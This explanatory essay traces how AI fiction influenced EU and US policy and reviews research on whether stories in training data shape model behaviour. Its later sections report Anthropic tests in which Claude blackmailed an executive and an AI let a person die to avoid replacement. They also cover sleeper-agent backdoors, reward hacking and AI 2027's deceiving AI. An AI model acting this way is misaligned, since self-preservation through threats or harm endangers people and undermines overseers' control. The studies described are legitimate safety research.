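Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics are more prominent in the resolution than Frankenstein. In stories he began publishing in the 1940s, robots may not harm people, must obey them unless that would cause harm, and must protect themselves unless that conflicts with the other two rules. The resolution prints these laws in a footnote, along with a law he added later about not harming humanity. Under "General principles", Parliament treats these fictional rules as though engineers already had some duty to follow them, stating that they "must be regarded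 as being directed at the designers, producers and operators of robots" because nobody can turn them into machine code.

Four months before the vote, Nevejans (2016), a legal scholar at the Université d'Artois, had objected to this in *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, a study that Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee had commissioned. Nevejans pointed out that Asimov kept the laws vague because that made for better plots. He also wrote them for robots, so applying them to people was a misreading.

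Nevejans was more worried about a proposal to make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for repairing any damage they caused. Companies are already persons in law, but people act for them. If a person also acted for the robot, Nevejans argued, the new status would add nothing. If nobody did, a machine with no will of its own would somehow have to take part in legal life. Insurance and a compensation fund would do more for victims. Nevejans thought supporters of the idea had got "a fanciful vision of the robot" from science fiction novels and films.

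That may be true of some supporters, but the study offers no evidence for it, and Mady Delvaux, the member of Parliament who drafted the resolution, gave a practical reason. Interviewed by Weng (2016) in *A European perspective on robot law*, she asked whether an owner should still be liable when a robot makes its own decisions, a question lawyers would have faced without Asimov. She called electronic personality an option for later, after more urgent problems such as self-driving cars and drones. She said her main source was Robolaw, an EU-funded research project she had heard about at a workshop in autumn 2014, and that its results "laid the cornerstone of our work". The National Law Review also describes the resolution as based on Robolaw's reports.

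Frightening stories influenced Nevejans too. The study warns that if robots ever became conscious, and therefore faster, cleverer and almost immortal, natural selection might destroy humanity. It recommends strict regulation of research that could make robots conscious.

Parliament changed the draft considerably before it voted.

| Subject | Draft, May 2016 | Resolution, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
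| Asimov's laws | Directed at designers, producers and operators unless robots become self-aware | Directed at the same people, with no mention of self-awareness |
| Electronic persons | Would have specific rights and obligations | A possibility "in the long run", with no mention of rights |
| Responsibility for damage | Calls for rules on how far a machine can be responsible | Asks whether new rules are needed on the liability of the various parties |
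| Robots with a greater ability to learn | Other parties bear less responsibility | The robot's trainer bears more |

In each row, the final text treats the robot more like a product and less like a character than the draft did. Parliament kept the references to science fiction but removed most of the ideas that resembled it. Nevejans's study may have contributed to these changes, though several other committees were also commenting on the draft at the time.

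### What reached the AI Act

The Commission replied in May 2017 with plans for work on product liability, insurance for autonomous cars and research funding, according to the National Law Review. More than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law, medicine and ethics signed an open letter calling electronic personhood inappropriate, as Digital Watch's *AI experts concerned about the idea of granting legal status to robots* reports. The European Parliament dropped the idea in 2020. Its *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* says that AI systems do not need legal personality, because the harm they do nearly always results from "someone building, deploying or interfering with the systems". It also cites Nevejans's study.

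The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mentions neither Frankenstein nor Asimov and creates no electronic persons. But *Artificial intelligence act*, a briefing on the law, includes the 2017 resolution among the calls by which Parliament led the European debate before the Commission proposed the Act in 2021.

Human control is the closest match in content between Asimov's stories and EU policy. The 2017 resolution considered it essential that people have control over intelligent machines "at all times", and the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Both are a little like Asimov's rule that robots must obey. But the Act's *Recital 27* cites a different source, the ethics guidelines that an independent expert group wrote for the Commission in 2019, which include human oversight among seven principles. Factories also had emergency stop buttons long before EU policymakers cited Asimov.

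The code of conduct for engineers that Parliament attached to the resolution includes the principle that robots should not harm a human. The code takes this principle from the medical maxim "first, do no harm", though it sounds like Asimov's first law.

The references to fiction are in separate clauses, so Parliament could have deleted the recitals on Frankenstein and Asimov's laws without changing any of its requests to the Commission. Fiction may still have made electronic personhood easier to imagine, in which case it helped produce the one proposal that Parliament later abandoned.

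### Biden and the Entity

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It required leading developers to give the government their safety test results. It also required the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to write standards for checking AI systems before release, and the Commerce Department to issue guidance on labelling text, images and sounds made by AI.

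That morning, Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly*, reported for the Associated Press that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* one weekend at Camp David. The film's villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine and kills its crew in the opening minutes. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, had watched it with Biden and said that if the president had not already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

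Biden was clearly concerned about AI before the film opened in July 2023. In June he had discussed AI with civil society groups in San Francisco and told them to take as long as they needed. On 21 July, nine days after the film reached American cinemas, he announced voluntary safety commitments by AI companies, which his staff must have been negotiating for some time. The order built on those commitments. His science advisers and his cabinet also each devoted two meetings to AI.

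Boak and O'Brien also explain why Biden made labelling a priority in the order. He had seen AI-made pictures of himself and his dog, and had heard software turn three seconds of somebody's voice into a fake conversation. He wanted to stop scammers from phoning old people in a relative's voice, and he believed the government had acted too late on social media. The Entity imitates a character's voice in the film, so the film may have reinforced what he had learned from the demonstrations, but Reed did not connect the two.

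Reed's remark is weaker evidence than the accounts of Reagan's question about *WarGames*. Nobody has reported that Biden asked an official whether the Entity was possible, or that anyone changed a clause of the order because of the film. Reed was also promoting the order, and the anecdote helped portray Biden as personally interested in the subject.

If Biden had picked another film that weekend, the order would almost certainly have appeared at the same time and with the same contents. ChatGPT had made AI a political issue, and unions and civil rights groups were pressing the White House about discrimination and jobs. The EU was finishing its own law. Vice President Kamala Harris planned to attend Britain's AI safety summit that same week, which gave the White House a reason to publish by then.

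President Biden's executive order on AI lasted less than fifteen months. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Soon after the order, the Commerce Department had set up an institute within NIST to test AI. That institute continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### *AI 2027* and the vice president

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* in April 2025 with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. They meant it as a forecast, with supporting research on computing power and timelines, but they told it month by month as a story.

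In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI systems that speed up AI research. China steals one of them. The company then finds signs that its newest AI is deceiving it and pursuing its own goals. The story has two endings. In one, officials and executives keep using the AI because China is close behind, and within a few years it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, they go back to a system they can monitor, build safer ones from it and keep control, although a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

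In an interview that May, Vance told Ross Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist who had earlier interviewed Kokotajlo, that he had read the paper. Douthat asked whether the American government would be able to pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too, which could leave Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI.

Vice President Vance's statement that he had read *AI 2027* is good documentary evidence, and it came within weeks of publication. But it shows only that he read the scenario, and the view he expressed was not new. In a speech in Paris that February, two months before the scenario came out, he had said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI. The same worry he expressed about pausing leads the characters to disaster in the first ending. He may have found the story convincing and still thought that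 the race with China left little choice.

That July the administration published an AI plan called *Winning the Race*. It included some research on understanding and controlling AI systems, which readers of *AI 2027* would have welcomed. But the plan doesn't mention the scenario, and researchers had been asking for such work for years.

### A clip from *The Matrix*

Concern about losing control of AI turned into concern about China even more abruptly at a hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party on 25 June 2025. The transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), records that Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix*, the 1999 film in which machines have enslaved humanity. He said it showed the last humans fighting "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control". He called this army a form of artificial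 general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI that matches or exceeds human capabilities and can act without human intervention.

He then said that China was "making an all-out push to dominate AGI", which would inevitably seek to "surveil and suppress us at every turn".

The machines in the film belong to no country and are dangerous because nobody controls them, while an AI that spies on Americans for the Chinese Communist Party is dangerous because the Party controls it. These dangers call for different policies. If people cannot control AGI, an American version could be as deadly as a Chinese one, and there is a case for everyone to slow down. If the danger lies in who controls it, the United States has a reason to hurry. Krishnamoorthi went from one danger to the other without an argument to connect them.

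A moment later he returned to the danger in the film, saying that nobody should release an AI, American or Chinese, until people knew it was safe. He was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to comply with the laws that apply to humans. So he used the same clip to support both competing with China and restraining American companies.

The clip didn't cause either bill Krishnamoorthi mentioned. Before playing it, he had announced the No Adversarial AI Act, which would stop federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian AI models. That bill followed the committee's investigation of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, which said in its privacy policy that it stored users' information on servers in China. The AGI Safety Act is closer to the film's plot, but he was already drafting it and chose the clip to illustrate his point.

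Without *The Matrix*, the members would still have discussed the same bills and the same rival, China. The committee exists to study competition with the Chinese Communist Party, and its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, had opened the hearing by declaring "a new Cold War" with AI at its centre. Krishnamoorthi had also shown news footage of a Chinese robot dog firing a machine gun.

### What the members asked about

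After the opening statement, no one else mentioned *The Matrix*. Members and witnesses returned several times to an experiment that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described in his testimony. Anthropic had asked its model Claude Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company and given it access to emails, which implied that the company would soon replace the model and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some runs Claude threatened to reveal the affair. Clark said that models from every major laboratory behaved similarly when tested.

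Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether he should be worried. Clark said no, because American companies look for such behaviour and publish what they find. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could behave one way for six months and then change. Clark said developers could hide such a "sleeper agent" in a model and that it was very hard to find. "I am not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn replied. Krishnamoorthi brought up another Anthropic test, in which an AI called Alex could avoid being replaced by letting a man called Kyle die. He asked whether Alex had chosen to save itself. Clark said models sometimes did such things in extreme circumstances and, when Krishnamoorthi pressed him, agreed that Alex had.

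These experiments are also fiction in part, because the researchers invented the company, the affair and Kyle. But they wrote only the situation and recorded what the model did, whereas the makers of *The Matrix* also decided how their machines would behave. The tests therefore provide limited evidence about real systems. Clark stressed that the blackmail came from an extreme situation and that nobody had yet seen it in the real world. People can easily leave out those qualifications when they retell the experiment as a short story about Alex and Kyle.

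The tests also supported a more specific request than the film did. Clark asked Congress to fund federal testing of AI models, including for behaviour like the blackmail, through the centre at NIST that remained after Biden's order ended. Testing there was still voluntary. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether high-risk uses should require a third-party check. Clark thought it was too early to decide, because government and industry first had to agree on the tests, ideally within a year.

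However, real evidence was no better than fiction at keeping the discussion on loss of control. Clark ended his account of the blackmail by saying, "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China." He then recommended tighter controls on exports of advanced chips. Within a few sentences, a test of an American company's own model had become a reason to restrict a rival, much as the film clip had.

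Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who worked for an AI policy group, was one of two people at the hearing who resisted this. He told the committee that there were two races. One was the familiar competition for economic and military advantage. The other was the approach of superintelligence, AI far beyond human abilities, which he described as "humanity against time". He wanted the United States to win the first, but if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, he thought it should consider narrow talks with China about limits that both sides could verify.

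Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked what would happen if China or Russia lost control of its AI systems, and whether that could endanger everyone even if the United States had its own under control. Her time had run out, so she asked the witnesses to answer in writing.

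## Whether AI-risk stories help or distort governance

Officials have cited *The Matrix*, *AI 2027* and a Tom Cruise film, but there is no clear sign that these works changed their decisions. AI-risk stories (films, novels and written scenarios in which AI causes great harm or escapes human control) could still affect governance more slowly, by shaping what officials and voters expect AI to do. Supporters think these stories prepare people for a real danger, while critics think they teach people to fear the wrong things. Researchers have recently tested some of these claims. They have also studied an effect that no earlier technology had, which arises because AI systems learn from stories about AI.

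### Making a danger thinkable

*Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 report by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, and a Cambridge research centre, sets out arguments on both sides. It followed four workshops with more than 150 scientists, scholars, journalists, politicians and others. The report says stories can inspire researchers and help people debate alternative futures. Some participants thought fear of nuclear power had been partly useful because it led engineers to build safety into the way they worked. These are informed opinions, not measurements, and nuclear engineers also had real accidents to learn from.

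Public awareness of AI risk has grown. In YouGov polls reported by New Humanist, the share of Britons who ranked AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction rose from 7 per cent in 2022 to 17 per cent in 2023. Fiction probably did not cause such a sudden rise, since *The Terminator* was nearly forty years old. ChatGPT had come out at the end of 2022, and in May 2023 leading AI scientists and executives signed a public statement about the risk of extinction.

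Officials can also use a story to check a policy, by asking which step in the story a proposed rule would have prevented and whether anyone would have noticed in time. *AI 2027* was specific enough for AI researchers to use in a similar way. In one passage, an AI plans to make its successor loyal to itself instead of to the company. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn this passage into a test question that asks an AI whom it would make its successor loyal to. No government is known to have checked a rule against the scenario.

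The detail that makes a scenario useful can also make it seem more likely than it is. Suppose a story has five steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before. The chance of the whole sequence is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. A rule designed for that one sequence might fail in others. The Royal Society's report recommends a range of credible scenarios that experts and other interested groups have agreed on.

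Stories also give people common references, but these can mislead. *Asimov for Lawmakers* (De Cooman and Petit, 2023) reports that many emerging AI laws mention Asimov's three laws of robotics, yet Asimov's stories are about those three laws failing. A lawmaker who hasn't read the stories might take the three laws as a model rather than as a warning about simple rules.

### The wrong danger

Films need physical characters and conflict, so film-makers tend to imagine AI as a humanoid robot that rebels. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), which announced a report on the subject, notes that Japanese fiction more often shows intelligent machines as friends or tools. The report warns that stories about implausible robots could distract people from biased automated decisions, loss of privacy and unreliable digital infrastructure. Governments might then regulate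 too heavily, or spend years regulating something that does not need it.

The report also warns that optimistic stories could persuade governments to leave an industry alone until it causes harm. The Technology Liberation Front's *Why the Endless Techno-Apocalyptica in Modern Sci-Fi?* (2022) is more one-sided, saying that "relentless dystopianism" is strongly shaping political ideas about AI and that "we are worse off for it". Both describe a risk of bad policy, but neither shows that a story produced a particular bad law.

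Part of the Royal Society's case is out of date. In 2018 it said human-like AI might be decades or centuries away, if it was possible at all. Since then, an AI has resisted human control outside of films, in the blackmail tests that Clark described to Congress.

Films are a poor guide to why AI systems misbehave. Skynet attacks because it sees people as a threat, whereas Anthropic's researchers mainly blame a gap in training for the blackmail by AI models in their tests. A regulator who expects a malicious machine may not think to ask what its developers trained it to do. Most robot-uprising films also say little about people misusing an AI that works as intended, although *Slaughterbots* is about that.

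### Pauses and licences

One law-journal article draws on social science to argue that decades of films and television about murderous computers have encouraged audiences to view AI negatively. It criticises three proposals: a voluntary industry pause, a moratorium imposed by law, and a federal agency that would license advanced AI. It argues that pauses may be hard to lift even after the reasons for them have gone, because people tend to prefer whatever arrangement they already have (status quo bias). It adds that licensing may stifle innovation and make the country less competitive. The article concludes that policymakers should account for the distorting influence of science fiction before deciding on such policies.

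The history of recombinant DNA is some evidence against the point about pauses. Scientists ended their 1974 moratorium at Asilomar after about seven months, and Cambridge's moratorium lasted about as long. In both cases the people who called for the pause had arranged a way to end it, through an international meeting or a review board with a deadline. An AI moratorium without such an arrangement might well last longer, particularly if ending it required a new law. But status quo bias can also work against regulation. If companies are already free to train whatever they like, people may prefer to keep it that way.

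Even if a film made someone afraid of AI, the policy they support may still be sound. To decide whether a pause is wise, officials need to know how dangerous the systems are and what society would lose from a delay. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues for regulatory restraint on grounds that don't depend on fiction's influence. It says that nobody can forecast technology reliably, and that early laws lead to biased enforcement and regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over its regulator. It favors having judges adapt general legal principles case by case instead.

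This is a stronger argument against early regulation, because it would still apply if fiction had no influence on how people see AI. But the DDT case shows that courts may need a legislature's help. Judges could force the government to act in 1971 only because Congress had strengthened the pesticide law in 1964. Courts also usually act after someone has been harmed, which is little use if the harm is catastrophic.

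### What science fiction viewers think

The evidence is mixed for the first step in the law-journal article's argument, that frightening stories turn audiences against AI. Young and Carpenter's survey found that people who had seen many science fiction films were more hostile to autonomous weapons. But other surveys found that people who watched more science fiction were more favourable to AI, gene editing and therapeutic cloning.

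Further evidence of this kind comes from an online survey of 1,015 American adults, conducted in February 2024 and published in 2025. The researchers used quotas to match the population on age, sex, race, education, income and region. Respondents said how often they watched science fiction, on a four-step scale, and whether they supported two technologies that do not yet exist, uploading human minds to computers and making other planets habitable.

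After the researchers controlled for age, politics, religion and other differences, each step up in viewing was associated with 0.31 points more support for mind uploading, on a scale from 0 to 4. It was also associated with 0.16 points more support for making planets habitable, and how immersed viewers felt in what they watched accounted for most of the latter association. Following science and technology news closely was more strongly associated with support for both, at about 0.4 points per step.

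The survey questioned people only once, so it can't show whether films make people enthusiastic or enthusiasts choose the films. It also did not ask about AI risk. But its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that dark stories simply put people off technology. The series *Black Mirror* has shown uploaded minds trapped as servants, yet science fiction viewers liked the idea of uploading more than other people did.

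### Whether doomsday talk hides present harms

Many critics fear that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. An opinion piece in Undark suggests that companies may encourage such talk because warning about a hypothetical threat costs them less than dealing with immediate harms. Britain's House of Lords has said that apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Some of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had the same worry about stories of superintelligence.

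Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this with three online experiments in 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 3,000 from the United States and Britain, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ.

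The table compares people who read the doomsday items with the control group. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the items had no effect. It is adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses. Researchers usually require a value below 0.05 to call a difference statistically significant.

| What people rated | Experiment | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
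|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | +0.28 on a 1–5 scale | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | +0.25 on a 1–5 scale | 0.01 |
| | Third | +0.31 on a 1–10 scale | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | +0.18 on a 1–5 scale | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | +0.12 on a 1–5 scale | 0.22 |
| | Third | +0.14 on a 1–10 scale | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | +0.36 on a 1–10 scale | 0.37 |
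| | Third | +0.07 on a 1–10 scale | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | −0.42 on a 1–10 scale | 0.051 |
| | Third | +0.11 on a 1–10 scale | 0.67 |

The doomsday items made people somewhat more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. The only sign of distraction was the fall in perceived impact in the second experiment, but that fall narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. Whatever they had read, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

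In a University of Zurich release, Hoes concludes cautiously that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The participants read a few news items, not novels, and the experiments did not measure the effect of growing up with killer robots on television. They also measured people's concerns, not government decisions. A person can worry about extinction and biased hiring software at once, but a parliamentary committee has limited time. The second experiment asked about support for AI policies, but the published analysis concentrates on how people perceived the risks. Even a large change in support might not have changed a law, as the polls on the nuclear freeze showed.

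Researchers would have to study agendas, budgets and laws to find out whether one danger crowds another out of policy. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI shows that officials can address both kinds of danger in one document, but it doesn't show whether they would have done more about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction.

### Racing and ridicule

Stories about an all-powerful AI may also make people want to build it first. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* says that presenting AI as an existential risk increases investment in the digital economy, at the expense of poorer countries. This is plausible because a machine that could defeat humanity would also seem able to defeat a rival country. But Vance and Krishnamoorthi were already concerned about China, and companies had a profit motive regardless of the stories.

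Fiction also gives sceptics an easy way to dismiss AI risk. Drezner's *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who divided the AI safety community into people with potentially addressable concerns about biased content and "people who saw Terminator too many times". Newspapers encourage the comparison. The Royal Society found that many British outlets illustrated discussions of AI safety with the Terminator.

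A claim's resemblance to a film is not evidence against it. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, a concern they describe as "once confined to science fiction". They consider it highly contested whether AI could escape human control, but a critic who wants to settle the question has to address the papers' arguments. A writer in Undark compared the danger to Skynet and saw no obvious path from current models to an AI with hostile intent. The blackmail tests have since weakened that argument, because a model can act against people's interests without anything like hatred.

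Without the films, sceptics would probably have found another comparison. *Big bang, low bar* describes a 2023 *Washington Post* article in which critics said warnings about AI sounded more like religion than research.

### Stories as training data

Stories about AI can affect the technology itself because language models learn from them, whereas *Silent Spring* could not change the chemistry of DDT. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Much of this text comes from the internet, and it includes novels, film summaries and safety research. Developers then train the model further to behave as a helpful assistant. If most AI characters in the text deceive people, the model may learn that this is how an AI behaves. The researcher Alex Turner calls this "self-fulfilling misalignment", where misalignment means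 behaviour that conflicts with what people want from the system.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, suggested filtering "AI doom" text out of training data, though this might make models less capable. It cited an experiment in which training on documents about reward hacking (cheating to get a high score) made models reward hack more.

In a controlled test, Tice and colleagues trained four versions of a fairly small model, each on a different mix of text about AI. They gave each version thousands of scenarios with a choice between two actions, one of which was harmful but useful to an AI pursuing its own goals. For two versions, about 1 per cent of the training text was invented documents that showed AIs behaving badly or well in situations like those in some of the scenarios. The table shows how often each version chose the harmful action.

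| Training text | Questions like the added documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Nearly all discussion of AI removed | 31 per cent | 22 per cent |
| Ordinary, plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Ordinary, plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9 per cent | 6 per cent |

Training text about AI clearly affected the model's answers, but the experiment does not show how much of the effect came from fiction. The filter removed stories about HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, along with most other discussion of AI, and the added documents included research papers and news reports as well as science fiction. The added documents about badly behaved AI had only a modest effect, which did not extend to the other questions.

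After identical assistant training, and with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary version chose the harmful action 34 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent for the version trained on text about well-behaved AI. Unexpectedly, the version with extra bad examples also did better than the ordinary one after that training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove. They trained each version only once, and the results cover only what a model would choose, because the models were too weak to carry out a plan.

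### The argument over Claude's blackmail

In May 2026 Anthropic blamed stories for Claude's blackmail, saying the original source of the behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil" (Euronews, 2026). Futurism's *Blame Game* described this as shifting responsibility to everyone who had ever written about AI.

The research behind the statement is more careful. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether Anthropic's later training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that the main problem was a gap in that training. Nearly all of Claude's safety training had consisted of conversations, whereas in the tests Claude could use tools and act on its own. They think that, without relevant training, Claude treated the situation as the start of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story would. In a related sabotage test, Claude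 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

They then trained models on invented stories about AIs that followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. The stories were not specifically about blackmail. Training on them and other documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Adding stories about AIs calmly handling difficult conversations reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the other documents alone.

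Training without stories also worked very well. When Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude to give users thoughtful advice about ethical dilemmas, its average rate of misbehaviour in three tests fell from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent. Training it on examples of an AI refusing to do wrong lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. Explaining why an action was wrong seems to have mattered more than showing the right action.

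*Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* objects that this research does not support the company's public claim. Hyperstition here means the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps bring it about. The objection is fair as applied to the word "evil". The experiments are good evidence that pretraining affects behaviour and that good stories can improve it, but a remedy can work without showing what caused the problem. Claude might have learned about blackmail from thrillers about people, and a test that gives it emails about an affair comes close to suggesting blackmail. A direct test would compare two capable models, one of them trained without stories about evil AI, in the same blackmail scenario.

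*Story Imprinting* (2026) suggests that stories about people may also teach AI models harmful behaviour. Researchers trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 short stories that had only human characters. In 100 of them, a helpful character began giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The trained model then gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations in which a user insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite. A version trained without those 100 stories gave harmful advice in under 1 per cent of conversations with insults.

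Models also picked up more habits from characters who resembled a helpful assistant than from rude or dismissive ones. If this holds for ordinary pretraining, a fictional doctor who is kind but secretly harms patients might be a worse influence than the Terminator, and removing every evil robot from the training data would not be enough. But the researchers trained a finished model on a concentrated set of stories, whereas in pretraining a few novels are mixed in with billions of other pages.

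Some commentators take the findings as a reason to write less gloomily. Marginal Revolution's *Self-fulfilling misalignment?* (2026) says the social return to "a positive world view" has never been higher. But the experiments don't support avoiding the subject of AI risk. Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI, and many of those examples had to describe the danger because they showed an AI considering a harmful action before rejecting it. Developers also choose their models' training text, so they can filter or supplement it without asking novelists and safety researchers to stop warning people. Tice and colleagues used hundreds of thousands of stories about well-behaved AI that another group had collected for the purpose.

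Better stories have not solved the problem either. After reporting progress on the blackmail tests, Anthropic tested models in other simulated workplaces and again found behavior that concerned it.
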